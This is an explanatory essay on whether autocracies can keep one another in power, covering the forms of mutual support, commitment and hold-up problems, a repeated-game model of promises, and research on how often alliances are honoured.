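# Distrust among autocracies and whether they can keep one another in power

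## What autocracies would need from one another to stay in power together

Autocratic governments often help one another survive. They lend money, sell weapons, block resolutions at the United Nations and pass on the tools they use to watch their own citizens. But they also spy on one another, hold back their best technology and sometimes let a partner fall. Whether a group of them could keep one another in power for decades depends partly on how much trust that requires, which scholars of international politics disagree about. Artificial intelligence also makes trust a practical problem, because a government that polices its population with another government's AI model depends on whoever controls the model.

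### Autocracy and entrenchment

An autocracy is a state whose population cannot remove its rulers through free and fair elections, though many autocracies do hold elections. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), the yearly survey of the V-Dem Institute in Gothenburg, classifies a country as an electoral democracy only if it has free, fair and recurring elections, universal suffrage, parties that can form and compete, elected officials who hold real power, and reasonable freedom for the media and civil society. By that standard, it counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025, with 74% of the world's people living in the autocracies. Allowing for measurement error, it puts the number of autocracies between 84 and 105.

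Entrenchment means that a ruler or regime becomes very hard to remove, for decades or longer. A ruler can lose power without the regime ending. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests are represented in the leadership group and whether those interests can constrain the dictator. When assassins killed Egypt's president Anwar Sadat, Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle, and the regime survived. When protests drove out the Shah of Iran in 1979, a clerical leadership replaced the monarchy, so the regime ended but the country stayed autocratic.

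Both patterns are common. Among the 280 autocratic regimes that Geddes and colleagues identified between 1946 and 2010, only about 45% of leadership changes brought the regime down, and more than half of the regimes that did break down gave way to another autocracy. Treating each change of leader as a change of regime therefore underestimates autocratic stability by about half, while counting only transitions to democracy makes autocratic regimes look about twice as durable as they are. The distinction also matters to foreign partners. A government that had staked its position on the Shah lost its friend in Tehran when he fell, even though the next rulers were also autocrats. In a personalist regime, where one ruler controls appointments and policy instead of a party or an army command, there may be little regime left to support once the ruler goes.

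Collective entrenchment occurs when several autocracies make one another harder to remove from power through lasting mutual support. The support is often lopsided, with a stronger state (the patron) helping a weaker regime (the client) whose survival partly depends on that help. Cohesion is the tendency of partners to keep supporting one another when doing so harms their own interests. Members of a group can trade heavily and issue friendly statements for years without showing how cohesive the group is.

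### What one autocracy can supply to another

In *Illiberal Regimes and International Organizations*, Cottiero, Hafner-Burton and colleagues (2024) assume that autocrats want above all to stay in office. They sort the threats to these rulers into coups from within the palace or the military, insurgencies, mass movements for political freedom, and pressure from foreign governments and lenders that attach conditions to their money. In *Understanding and Interrupting Modern Day Authoritarian Collaboration*, Cottiero (2024) matches such threats with the help that partners give, and argues that autocrats cooperate mainly to protect themselves and much less to spread autocracy. Bisley, in *The rise of authoritarian cooperation*, and Kurlantzick, in *The Iran War Is Highlighting—and Expanding—Authoritarian Collaboration*, describe later cases from the wars in Ukraine and Iran.

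| What a partner supplies | Threat it mainly answers | Example | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | Economic crisis and the protest that may follow | The Arab Monetary Fund, a regional lender, quickly provided cash to Bahrain's monarchy during the Arab Spring uprisings | Cottiero |
| Trade outside the reach of sanctions | Sanctions | China went on buying Iranian oil during the 2026 war, through tankers that evade sanctions | Kurlantzick |
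| Arms and the means to make them | Foreign attack, insurgency | Russia sent Iran drones that it had adapted after fighting in Ukraine | Kurlantzick |
| Troops | Mass protest, insurgency, foreign attack | The Collective Security Treaty Organization, a Russian-led alliance, intervened in Kazakhstan during the protests of 2022 | Cottiero and colleagues |
| Vetoes at the United Nations | Sanctions and other foreign pressure | Russia and China blocked international action against Syria and Myanmar | Bisley |
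| Surveillance tools, including AI | Mass protest, organised opposition | China agreed with several African governments to introduce facial recognition and the collection of biometric data | Cottiero |

Client states also help their patrons. Iran shared its drone technology so that Russian factories could build their own versions, and North Korea sent Russia munitions and thousands of soldiers. Bisley points out that this departs from the Cold War pattern, since the junior partners are now arming a great power.

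Autocracies can help one another with surveillance in ways that go well beyond selling cameras. Cottiero notes that Chinese hackers targeted opponents of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, in 2017 and 2018, before an election. State-owned technology companies from China and the United Arab Emirates have worked together on surveillance software, and some autocracies have been willing to share algorithms and exchange data. AI is harder to match to a single threat than a tank or a loan, because the police, the censors and the army can all use the same model.

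Foreign weapons are of doubtful use to a ruler facing a coup, because the army is already armed, and a UN Security Council veto does not stop officers from seizing power. Casey (2020), in *The Durability of Client Regimes*, studied all autocratic client regimes from 1946 to 2010 and found that sponsorship by the United States, France or Britain was not associated with a client's survival, while Soviet sponsorship lowered the risk of collapse. Casey argues that this is because the Soviet Union made its clients adopt effective measures against coups, while the Western powers gave no such help and left their clients open to military overthrow.

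That result is evidence against the common assumption that a powerful friend is enough to keep a ruler in power. Protecting a ruler from his own officers presumably means letting foreigners help run the army and the secret police, which takes about as much trust as one government can place in another. But Casey uses the word "imposing" for what the Soviet Union did, and a patron strong enough to impose its help may not need the client's trust first.

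### Three levels of cooperation

These forms of help differ in how much each side has to trust the other. Cottiero distinguishes coordination, which includes agreements that enforce themselves because nobody gains by leaving, from the more difficult kind of cooperation, in which the parties have reasons to defect. It is also useful to distinguish arrangements in which one side can cut off the help whenever it chooses.

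In a one-off exchange, both sides gain at once. When China buys a cargo of Iranian oil, China gets fuel and Iran gets cash, and neither has to rely on what the other will do next year. If one side cheats, the other loses the value of one cargo and can stop trading. Copying another government's laws requires even less trust, because a government can do it without the other's goodwill or even its knowledge. Governments in Central Asia, the Middle East and Africa have copied one another's laws that make civil society groups register as "foreign agents".

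In **standing support**, one partner promises to act in a crisis that has not yet come. The treaty that Russia and North Korea signed in June 2024, for example, commits each to aid the other in a conflict. Cottiero and colleagues describe how such a bargain works in organisations of autocracies. A ruler who faces threats both now and later contributes money or personnel today, expecting the other members to come to the rescue when a later threat arrives. They see no fundamental limit to such cooperation beyond the members' resources, but leave whether it happens as an empirical question.

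By the time a rescue is needed, the helper has already received the other regimes' contributions, and the rescue may have become expensive or dangerous. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, in which nobody believes a promise because the promiser will later gain by breaking it and no one can enforce it. Bisley reads the Russian–North Korean pledge mostly as a diplomatic signal, partly because Russia's army is already stretched and North Korea can do little far from its own peninsula.

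In a shared system, one partner relies on something that another controls, every day and not only in a crisis. Kurlantzick reports that China provided Iran with satellite navigation during the 2026 war. Even if Iran owned every receiver on its territory, it would still depend on a foreign operator that could degrade or withdraw the signal.

A shared AI system is an AI model, or its computing hardware or data, that two or more governments rely on and at least one of them does not fully control. If a police force identifies faces with a model that runs in the supplier's data centres, the police have to trust that the service will stay on, that it works as described, and that it is not sending the supplier a record of their searches. The supplier worries chiefly that the client will copy the system or let a rival see it. These doubts arise each time somebody uses the system, whereas the doubt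 about a promise of troops is whether they will come on the day they are needed.

In practice the levels overlap. Venezuela acquired advanced air defences from Russia, which looks like a simple exchange of the first kind, but the equipment was not working when American forces seized President Nicolás Maduro. Bisley leaves open whether Venezuela had failed to maintain it or a divided elite was to blame. If maintenance was the problem, the value of the purchase depended on the spare parts and technicians that followed it.

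### When distrust would matter

How much distrust limits collective entrenchment depends on which of these levels regimes need to survive. If regimes fall when outside support fails, they depend on promises and on systems that others control, so distrust is a real limit. If each regime can entrench itself alone, or with goods it can buy and take home, distrust matters fairly little, and all of them could stay in power for fifty years without trusting one another.

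Autocracies seem to differ in how much outside help they need to stay in power. Iran and Russia sent military help to Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria after the uprising of 2011, and it still eventually fell, which at least suggests that it could not survive on its own. Rich autocracies, however, can pay for their own police. Autocracies produced nearly half of the world's economic output in 2022, about double their share in the 1990s, and Kurlantzick observes that this wealth has helped them build more repressive states at home.

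Egypt, Jordan, Morocco and Vietnam fit neither description well. They are repressive to varying degrees but, by Kurlantzick's account, have little to do with the network of autocracies, often because they have close economic and strategic ties with democracies. Egypt, for example, relies on American aid. Even if such regimes last a long time, that would not be evidence that autocracies can keep one another in power.

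### Two starting positions

For a long time most scholars and officials thought that autocrats were too insular and too brittle to cooperate for long. An insular government hides its intentions and internal quarrels, so outsiders cannot tell how far to trust its promises. A brittle one may intend to keep a promise but lose power before it can. Autocracies joined fewer formal international organisations than democracies did, and the conventional wisdom held that they made less attractive military allies. Events in the 1990s and 2000s seemed to support this view. In the Commonwealth of Independent States, which succeeded the Soviet Union, economic integration made limited progress and members continued to dispute their borders. Cottiero and colleagues recall that researchers who studied new regional bodies in Africa, the Middle East and Latin America were similarly pessimistic and thought some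 of them looked designed to fail.

The recent view is that autocracies now form an organised network. E-International Relations' *Rethinking the ‘Illiberal International’* (2025) credits Nic Cheeseman, Matías Bianchi and Jennifer Cyr with the clearest statement of this thesis, under the name "illiberal international". The Council on Foreign Relations' *The New, Broader Alliance of Autocracies* describes at least sixteen countries, in addition to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, that have moved over five to seven years from occasional favours to formal ties and early common institutions. It acknowledges that their interests sometimes conflict.

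In 2026 the campaign group Action for Democracy published an Authoritarian Collaboration Index, which lists about 72,000 acts of collaboration since January 2024 in seven categories, including finance, propaganda and the pursuit of dissidents abroad. China, Russia and Iran account for two-thirds of these acts, according to the Greek newspaper To Vima. Kurlantzick takes the index as a sign that the collaboration is no longer ad hoc, but grants that the network could not save Assad or Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian prime minister who lost an election in April 2026.

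The two sides disagree partly because they look at different evidence. Counting treaties and formal organisations misses a good deal of cooperation. The absolute monarchs of the Middle East, for example, sign few treaties with one another, yet Cottiero describes them as cooperating closely through secret, informal arrangements. Counting events can overstate cooperation, because the total can grow quickly through dealings that require almost nothing of the partners. Bisley cites a count of 61 military exercises involving at least two of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea between 2003 and 2021, and another 35 between 2022 and 2025. The pace has clearly risen, but the joint deployments for which those armies were training have yet to take place.

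## Why rulers cannot bind themselves to one another

When one ruler promises to rescue another, nobody can make him keep the promise. In *High, Dry and Allied*, a study of when a state may rightly desert an ally, Rubin (2026) assumes that agreements between states are unenforceable. One of his examples is France, which did not help its ally Russia in the 1904–05 war with Japan. Democracies face the same problem, but autocracy probably makes it worse, and much more so in some autocracies than in others.

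### The commitment problem

Governments often distrust one another because they do not know what the other side wants. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon describes a kind of distrust that would remain even if they knew everything. He imagines two gunslingers, each of whom would most like to shoot the other in the back but would rather live in peace than risk a gunfight. Without a sheriff to enforce a truce, neither can rely on one, because each knows that the other would gain by breaking it.

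Fearon was writing about adversaries, but friends can be in the same position when a client asks its patron for a promised rescue. Even if the two leaders like and understand each other, both may have expected all along that the patron would not intervene.

A patron also learns little by asking a client how secure it is, since a secure client may exaggerate the danger to get more aid, and a failing one may hide its weakness to keep the patron from withdrawing support. Fearon shows that a listener has no reason to act on a statement when making it requires no sacrifice and the speaker could gain by lying. Actions that require sacrifice are more informative. Stalin doubted that Mao would fight for Soviet aims, so he treated the Korean War as a test and promised a substantial investment in the alliance if China intervened vigorously. Mao proved that he meant what he said by sending troops, at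 great sacrifice.

### What autocracy adds

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, Svolik attributes much of what happens inside dictatorships to the lack of an independent authority that can enforce agreements between a dictator, his allies and the people who carry out repression. Violence is the final way of settling disputes. According to Boix and Svolik (2009), dictators do not create such an authority because it would check their own power. Svolik could establish how 303 of the dictators who lost office unconstitutionally between 1946 and 2008 fell. Regime insiders removed 205 of them, and popular uprisings only 32.

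This argument concerns politics inside a regime, and Svolik's data do not test whether it extends to relations between regimes. Part of it does not, because a dictator can arrest a minister who trusted him but not a foreign president, who has an army and a border. But like the minister, a foreign partner has few domestic institutions to rely on. Where courts are independent, a foreign lender can sue the government, and officials have to follow a treaty that the legislature has written into law, but an autocrat can overrule the judge. He also makes policy in secret, so his partners may not learn that he is reconsidering until he has acted, and in a personalist regime he can reverse the policy without persuading anyone.

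The political scientist Jessica Weeks showed in 2008 that this picture fits only some autocracies. Scholars had argued that democracies make more believable threats because voters punish leaders who back down. Weeks pointed out that a party committee or a group of generals can also punish a leader if its members can coordinate, if they dislike backing down, and if foreigners can see that the leader is vulnerable. Soviet officials removed Nikita Khrushchev in 1964 after securing the cooperation of the secret police (the KGB). Nearly all of these officials kept their posts. In a personalist regime, the ruler controls the secret police himself, and his officials would probably fall with him.

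Weeks tested this on 1,582 disputes between 1946 and 1999 in which one state threatened or used force against another. A target that believes a threat should be less likely to respond with force. The estimated chance of such a response was about 27% when the challenger was a stable democracy, a single-party regime, or a monarchy in which the royal family rules together. It was 37% for military regimes, 44% for new democracies, and 48% for personalist regimes. Kings who rule alone also seemed to meet more resistance, though that difference could be due to chance.

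Research on treaties supports this. Chyzh (2014), in *Can You Trust a Dictator*, found that only "bosses", personalist rulers who govern through a party, complied with agreements less than democracies did, although they signed more of them. All types of regime were also less likely to comply when their treaty partner was a boss, so an untrustworthy partner seems to make others less trustworthy. *Credible Autocracies*, a thesis from the University of California, Los Angeles, found that party-dominant regimes clash with one another about as often as democracies do, and attributes this to the power-sharing agreements that already restrain their leaders at home.

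It is less clear that answering to colleagues would make an autocrat rescue a friend. A politburo may punish a leader who bluffs against an enemy, because the bluff damages the country's reputation or shows that he is incompetent, but it might be relieved if he declined to spend money and soldiers on a foreign dictator. Counts of broken alliances are a more direct test of whether autocrats keep their commitments to one another. Regimes also change type. Svolik's example of leaders whom their colleagues could restrain was China under Jiang Zemin and Hu Jintao, and China has since abolished its presidential term limit.

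### When repeated dealings are enough

Rulers have so far had no outside enforcer for their promises to one another, though someone may devise one, perhaps with the help of AI. They have had to rely on what each would lose by breaking a promise. That loss can be large when two rulers deal with each other every year. Game theory has a standard condition for when the prospect of such a loss is enough to make both keep their word.

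Let R be what a ruler gains from a year of cooperation, T the larger gain from betraying a partner who is still cooperating, and P the small gain from a year of mutual hostility. Let d be the ruler's patience, meaning the weight he puts on next year's gains compared with this year's, and s the chance that the relationship continues from one year to the next. If a single betrayal leads to hostility for good, cooperation holds when

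d × s ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

A ruler who betrays his partner gains T − R this year and then loses R − P in each later year. He gives later losses less weight the further off they are, both because he is impatient and because the relationship might have ended by then. Weighted this way, the losses add up to (R − P) × ds / (1 − ds). Betrayal brings no net gain if this sum is at least T − R, and rearranging that inequality gives the condition.

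If T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the threshold is (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. With d = 0.9 and s = 0.8, d × s = 0.72, so the promise holds. If a rival power then offers to lift sanctions on the ruler in return for dropping his partner, and this raises T to 9, the threshold becomes (9 − 3) / (9 − 1) = 0.75. The promise now fails, though the ruler is as patient as before. The table adds two variations, keeping R = 3 and P = 1. Its totals are what the ruler can expect over the life of the relationship, after discounting.

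| Case | T | d × s | Threshold | Total from cooperating | Total from betraying | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 5 | 0.72 | 0.50 | 10.7 | 7.6 | Holds |
| Larger temptation | 9 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 10.7 | 11.6 | Fails |
| Larger temptation, but s = 0.9 | 9 | 0.81 | 0.75 | 15.8 | 13.3 | Holds |
| Small temptation, but d = 0.6 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 5.8 | 5.9 | Fails |

In the first two cases future cooperation is worth about 5.1 to the ruler, so he will give up as much as 5.1 to preserve it. Keeping the promise means giving up 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, so he keeps it in the first and breaks it in the second. His partner therefore learns very little about what he will do when he has to give up 6 from ten years of seeing him give up 2. This is a particular problem for promises of rescue, which require almost no sacrifice until the crisis comes.

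Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation under the security dilemma*, similarly concluded that states are more likely to cooperate when they gain little by exploiting each other, when cooperation brings large gains and when mutual hostility would do them serious harm. Sanctions could therefore push autocracies together, since a regime with few other partners has more to lose from a quarrel. But the country that imposed the sanctions can also offer to lift them for a ruler who changes sides, which raises T, the payoff for defecting.

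The condition assumes that the betrayed side survives to retaliate. Fearon's gunslingers cannot build trust by meeting every day, because the first betrayal may kill the victim and leave nobody to punish the killer. Most deals between autocracies do not carry that risk, but a client that lets foreign officers help run its army and secret police gives its patron the means to replace it, perhaps before it can retaliate.

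### Successors and long-lived rulers

Part of the risk in s is that a ruler dies or loses power. His successor did not make the promise and may have come to office with the support of people who opposed it. This can happen even when the regime survives. Anwar Sadat inherited Gamal Abdel Nasser's regime in Egypt in 1970, along with its close ties to Moscow, and within two years expelled the Soviet military advisers.

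The risk grows with the number of rulers a deal needs. Suppose that each has an independent 95% chance of surviving the year and that successors always abandon the deal. For two rulers, s is about 0.90, and with d = 0.9 the product is 0.81, above even the harder threshold of 0.75. For five rulers, s falls to 0.77 and the product to 0.70, which is too low. This calculation overstates the danger, because real successors often keep their predecessors' friends, but a pact among many personal rulers is still more fragile than any of the friendships within it.

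But elected leaders also leave office, often sooner than autocrats. Svolik describes "established" autocrats who have gathered so much power that their allies can no longer threaten them. Fidel Castro ruled Cuba for half a century. A ruler who expects another twenty years in office has more to lose by ruining a useful friendship than a president with two years left, so the ruler has a higher s in the formula and perhaps a higher d.

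An established autocrat became secure by removing the colleagues who could have punished him for breaking a promise. He can expect to rule for a long time, but he is also free to break his word. A leader who answers to a strong party has less freedom and perhaps a shorter tenure, but his successor will probably come from the same party and inherit its foreign commitments. Because even an established autocrat eventually dies, the party looks like the better guarantee of a promise meant to last several decades.

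### Shifts in power

A promise can also fail because one side grows stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, examines bargains between a weak but rising state and a stronger state that expects to decline. The rising state can promise generous terms, but both sides know it will want better terms for itself once it has grown. If the shift in power is large and fast enough, the declining state prefers to fight while it still has the advantage.

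In Powell's simplest case, with very patient states, war breaks out if D × (1 − c) > c, where D is the rise in the weaker state's chance of winning and c is the share of the disputed goods that a war would destroy. If war would destroy a fifth of the goods, the weaker state's chance of winning has to rise by more than 25 percentage points. If the shift is slower or smaller, the states can still reach a peaceful bargain.

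Allies would seldom go to war to protect a lead over each other, but a patron can take the milder step of refusing to share whatever would let its client outgrow it. Powell also considers bargains over things that are sources of power, such as the Golan Heights, where a concession today weakens the side that makes it in every later negotiation. Advanced technology is similar. In these models, a state can make many small concessions without a breakdown, provided that none of them shifts the balance sharply. By the same reasoning, a supplier might sell slightly outdated equipment for decades and still refuse the one transfer that would let the buyer do without the supplier.

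Wang (2025) applies a related idea to alliances led by a superpower. A superpower willingly subsidises its allies as long as it is much richer than everyone else. As its lead shrinks, it comes to resent the subsidies and ends them, and beyond a certain point it abandons the allies and begins to prey on them. Wang predicts on theoretical grounds that the change will be abrupt after a long period of stability. If this is right, a long record of support is weak evidence that support will continue.

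### Hold-up

One side can gain power over another without a stronger army or a faster-growing economy. Fearon interprets the 1991 war over Kuwait as an attempt to stop Iraq from controlling so much oil that it would have great leverage over countries that relied on the oil. Fewer competing sellers would have meant higher prices, whatever Saddam Hussein intended.

In a related problem that economists call hold-up, a supplier demands new concessions once the buyer can no longer switch cheaply. Suppose two companies each offer a police ministry a surveillance system for $10 million a year. Before it signs, the ministry can use each company's offer to bargain with the other. Once it has installed the cameras, trained its staff and stored its records in one company's format, switching would cost $40 million. If the system has ten years left to run, the supplier can charge almost $14 million a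 year without making it worthwhile to switch (ignoring interest). Alternatively, the supplier's government can leave the price alone and ask for a political favour of similar value.

A ministry that expects its supplier to raise the price may pay for two systems or build a worse one at home. Both sides lose, because the supplier would gladly have promised not to raise the price if anyone could have believed it. A supplier with many foreign customers has a reason to restrain itself, since the others may stop buying if they see it exploit one of them. That reason is weaker among autocracies that keep their contracts secret.

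Clients can also do this to patrons. A government that has spent ten years and several billion dollars keeping one ruler in office cannot recover the money if he falls. He can therefore ask for more, and his warning that he will fall without it is quite believable.

### Abandonment and entrapment

Allies fear both abandonment and entrapment. *Navigating the Twin Risks in Alliance Security Dilemma* (Peh, Park and Paik, 2026) defines abandonment as an ally's leaving the alliance or withholding its support. Entrapment happens when a state gets involved in an ally's conflict despite having little or no stake in it. Reducing one danger tends to increase the other, as *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (Snyder, 1984) explains. If a patron backs its client firmly, the client worries less about abandonment but may pick more fights. If the patron holds back, the client behaves more cautiously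 but may look for another protector.

Snyder also observes that a state has more bargaining power over an ally when its commitment is weak and ambiguous, while a firm, explicit commitment does more to deter an enemy. A patron that wants obedience therefore has a reason to leave its client unsure of its support, and may not want to remove all of the distrust between them.

According to Snyder, the dilemma is more severe with several great powers than with two. Before 1914 the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, recognised that closer ties with France and Russia were alarming Germany, but he feared losing both partners if he tried to reassure Germany. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union could deal with each other while worrying much less about what their allies would do.

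The dilemma is harder for weaker allies. Peh and colleagues argue that these allies fear both outcomes intensely because they can neither prevent them nor easily escape them. They study South Korea during three nuclear crises between the United States and North Korea from 1993 to 2018. South Korea consulted Washington, sought support from other countries and offered inducements to the North, while trying to show that it remained a loyal ally. It was a democracy allied to another democracy, so the dilemma does not come from autocracy.

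Autocracy may make entrapment more frightening, though. If regime insiders are the people most likely to depose a ruler, he takes a serious risk by sending the army, or the units that protect him, to fight for another regime. Rubin argues that a state may justifiably break its promise to defend an ally if it reasonably expects the ally to entrap it soon and warnings cannot reduce the danger. A ruler who wants to stay out of a war can use this argument as an excuse, whether or not it is ethically sound, because he can usually describe his partner as reckless.

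Governments try to manage both risks when they write the treaty. In a dissertation on defence alliances since the Second World War, Leppo argues that they adjust how precisely the treaty sets out the conditions for helping and how closely the allies integrate their forces. Vague conditions make entrapment less likely, but they also make it easier for an ally not to help.

### Ideologies with one centre

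Rulers who share beliefs may help one another even when they gain nothing by it. Stephen Walt, in *The Origins of Alliances*, accepts that states with similar ideologies are somewhat more likely to ally, but he expects security to matter more. He also argues that an ideology divides its followers if it requires them to form a single movement under one leader.

A king can recognise another king without taking orders from him, but communist parties that accept a single world movement have to decide who leads it. The other ruling parties must then give up some independence or challenge the leader's reading of the doctrine, and a challenge is dangerous because every ruler in the movement justifies his power by the same doctrine. Pan-Arab nationalism, which aimed to unite the Arab countries, had the same problem. In the 1950s and 1960s Nasser was as harsh towards fellow nationalists who would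 not follow him as he was towards the conservative monarchies.

By Walt's reasoning, today's autocracies should be less prone to this kind of split. China, Russia and Iran do not ask one another to accept a common doctrine or a single leader. Their main shared belief is that foreigners should stay out of their internal affairs. They can all hold it without threatening one another, but it gives them little reason to fight for one another's regimes.

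## How often alliances hold, and whether autocracies break them more

Military alliances are probably the easiest promises between states to check, because governments write them down and wars show who kept them. Even so, estimates of how often allies keep their promises range from about a quarter of the time to about three quarters. Much of that spread comes from researchers counting different things.

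### How researchers count kept promises

Researchers start with a list of wars and look up which of the fighting states belonged to an alliance at the time. They then read the treaty to see whether the war triggered its terms, since a treaty may cover only attacks by certain enemies or in a certain region. If it did, they record whether each ally kept its promise. *Measuring alliance reliability* (Storm 2023) sets out the usual rules. An ally honours a defence pact by fighting on its partner's side, and a neutrality pact by either staying out of the war or fighting on its partner's side. It violates a pact if it fights against its partner, or if it stays out of the war after promising to help.

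How often alliances appear to hold also depends on the thresholds for war and participation. In one widely used dataset, a conflict counts as a war only if it causes at least 500 battle deaths within twelve months, and a state counts as a participant only if it loses at least 100 people in battle or contributes at least 1,000 troops. By this rule, an ally that sends weapons, money and 900 advisers, and loses fewer than 100 of them, would be counted as breaking its promise to fight.

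Two studies from 1980 looked only at whether states joined their allies' wars, and found that they did in 27% and 23% of cases. But many treaties only oblige members to consult one another or remain neutral, and others don't apply to the war in question. The United States and Pakistan both belonged to the Southeast Asia Treaty Organization, for example, but the American commitment covered only communist aggression. When Pakistan fought India in 1971, the United States could stay out without violating that treaty, though it had also promised to help Pakistan in a separate 1959 agreement.

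Estimates of how often states fulfil their alliance commitments are much higher when researchers check the terms of each treaty. Leeds (2003), in *Alliance Reliability in Times of War*, found that states fulfilled about 75% of their commitments between 1816 and 1944. Berkemeier and Fuhrmann (2018) used a similar approach but continued to 2003, and found rates of 50% for all alliances and 41% for defence pacts. With updated data, Chiba, Johnson and Leeds (2025), in *What Does it Mean to be a Reliable Ally?*, estimate that states fulfilled about two thirds of the alliances invoked by wars over two hundred years.

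### Why the estimates differ

Most of the gap between 75% and 41% comes from the years after 1945. Storm counts 102 tests in Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, 59 before 1945 and 43 after. Combined with the published percentages, these counts imply that allies kept 36 of the first 59 promises (61%) but only 6 of the next 43 (14%). The earlier studies also included promises not to attack a partner, which a state can keep by doing nothing, and this may explain some of the remaining difference.

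The fall from 61% to 14% may not reflect a collapse in good faith. Wars between states became less common after 1945 while alliances multiplied, so the later figure rests on an unusual minority of pacts. Of the defence alliances active before 1945, 53% were tested in war, compared with only 19% of those active afterwards.

Large alliances also distort the count. If an enemy attacks one member of a twenty-state pact and two of the others come to its aid, a researcher who counts each ally separately records two kept promises and seventeen broken ones, all from a single war. Chiba and colleagues therefore estimate reliability separately for alliances and for individual allies. They still find lower reliability after the Second World War, particularly in alliances of more than two states, but that result depends on a small number of closely related cases.

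The American record shows how odd the coding can be. In Berkemeier and Fuhrmann's data, the United States has not fulfilled a single alliance commitment since 1945. Storm reviewed the cases and found five real tests. Two come from the brief 1969 war between Honduras and El Salvador. The United States had promised to defend both countries, so it could not have fought for one without fighting against the other. Another is the 1958 crisis, when China shelled islands held by Taiwan. American warships escorted supply convoys to the islands, but the United States did not join the fighting, and the case counts as a violation. Most American defence treaties with a single partner oblige each side only to "act to meet the common danger" in line with its constitution, which leaves open whether it has to fight.

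For these reasons, 14% is too low as a general estimate of the chance that an ally will help. Two thirds seems a better working figure, though it may be somewhat too high given the weaker record since 1945.

### Are autocracies less reliable?

Leeds reasons that because alliances are burdensome to form, leaders mostly sign the ones they expect to honour. Violations should then happen mainly when something has changed since the signing, or when the violator has little to lose. The data from 1816 to 1944 fit both predictions. Changes in a state's power or in how it made policy strongly predicted violation. Leeds also found that non-democracies and major powers were more likely to violate their alliances, and a client that relies on an autocratic great power has a patron that is both.

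Some changes of ruler, but apparently not all, also make alliances less likely to last. Leeds, Mattes and Vogel (2009), in *Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments*, studied two-member alliances between 1919 and 2001. They found that non-democracies were more likely to end an alliance before its scheduled date after a new leader came to power with the support of different groups in society. Such changes had no effect in democracies. This fits the argument that a ruling party is a better guarantee than a single ruler, since a party's successive leaders usually depend on the same supporters.

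Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Why Democracies May Actually Be Less Reliable Allies*, dispute the claim that democracies are more reliable allies. Democracies' alliances tend to last, but they argue that this may only reflect which partnerships governments choose to formalise. Informal promises from democracies are weak because governments change and well-organised interest groups can sway policy, so democracies gain the most from putting a promise into a treaty. A long-lived treaty is therefore poor evidence that its members would fight for one another. Gartzke and Gleditsch instead looked at whether allies intervened, and concluded that democracies may be the less reliable partners. However, Leeds also studied conduct in wartime, so the difference between measuring duration and measuring intervention cannot explain the whole disagreement.

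Both sides may be partly measuring geography. Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, point out that democracies cluster in peaceful regions. Western Europe has had a long peace after a long history of violent conflict, whereas many autocracies still dispute territory with their neighbours. Peace may also help to produce democracy, because a state under threat tends to build up its army and concentrate power. Members of an alliance in a peaceful region are seldom called on to act, so they have few chances to break it.

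Nieman and Gibler modelled regime type and the threat environment together, using data on how alliances ended from 1920 to 2001, and found that the threat environment predicted reliability but regime type did not. In a related paper, *Taking Democratic Differences Seriously*, they found that alliances formed during times of conflict were especially unreliable. Democracies in danger have also deserted one another. Nieman and Gibler give the example of France abandoning Czechoslovakia in 1938.

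Nieman and Gibler's argument seriously challenges the idea that autocracy itself makes allies unreliable, but data on treaty terminations cannot directly overturn Leeds's findings about war. A government can end a treaty in peacetime without deserting anyone, and it can leave a treaty in force while refusing to help. Even if Nieman and Gibler are right, autocracies' alliances would still fail more often than those of democracies, because autocracies are more often in dangerous places. A regime could not fix this by strengthening its ruling party, though it might by settling its borders.

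The studies by Chyzh and Weeks suggest that differences among autocracies may matter as much as the gap between autocracy and democracy. Mattes and Rodríguez (2014) studied cooperation in general in *Autocracies and International Cooperation*. They argued that single-party regimes are closer than personalist regimes to democracies in accountability, policy stability and openness to outside observers. In their data, single-party regimes also cooperated more. On this evidence, a group of party-run autocracies should be more dependable than a group of personal rulers, and perhaps not much less dependable than a group of democracies.

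### Promises that war does not test

An enemy that expects an ally to fight may decide not to attack, and the alliance then works without entering the data. Enemies are more likely to attack states whose allies look unreliable. The tested alliances are therefore probably less reliable than average, and Storm concludes that the counts may understate how reliable alliances are. War tested only 5 of the 19 defence alliances that the United States had between 1945 and 2003. NATO was not among the five. Its members invoked their mutual defence clause after the attacks of 11 September 2001, but this did not count as a test because the attackers were not a state.

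Nieman and Gibler argue that some alliances survive only because nobody wants to attack their members, which makes it harder to credit untested alliances with being reliable. In a 2019 draft, they found that alliances meant to deter an enemy were particularly unreliable. Even forty years without an attack don't show whether the allies would have kept their promise. To judge that, a researcher would need to know whether an enemy had seriously considered attacking and why it held back, and governments rarely publish that information.

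A bigger gap in the data for autocrats is that almost all of these figures concern wars between states, whereas dictators lose power mostly to their own officials and officers. Mokry (2026), in *Security ties between autocracies*, makes regime survival central to the subject for this reason. If a president's guards arrest him, none of these datasets counts the arrest as triggering a defence treaty, and an ally would have very little time to respond.

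Civil wars are somewhat closer to what autocrats fear. *Alliances and Civil War Intervention* (Johnson, Leeds and Savun, 2024) covers foreign intervention in civil conflicts from 1975 to 2017. Governments with defence pacts were more likely to receive both troops and other help from their allies. Treaties that required only consultation were associated with support in the form of equipment, training and intelligence. States that had signed non-aggression or neutrality pacts were no more likely to help the government, but they were less likely to help the rebels. Such pacts can still be useful to an insecure ruler, since a neighbour can help him a little just by closing its border to his opponents.

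These are associations, and states may sign defence pacts with governments they would have rescued anyway. The study also covers democracies. Still, it suggests that written promises can matter in domestic conflicts, at least when the fighting lasts long enough for help to arrive.

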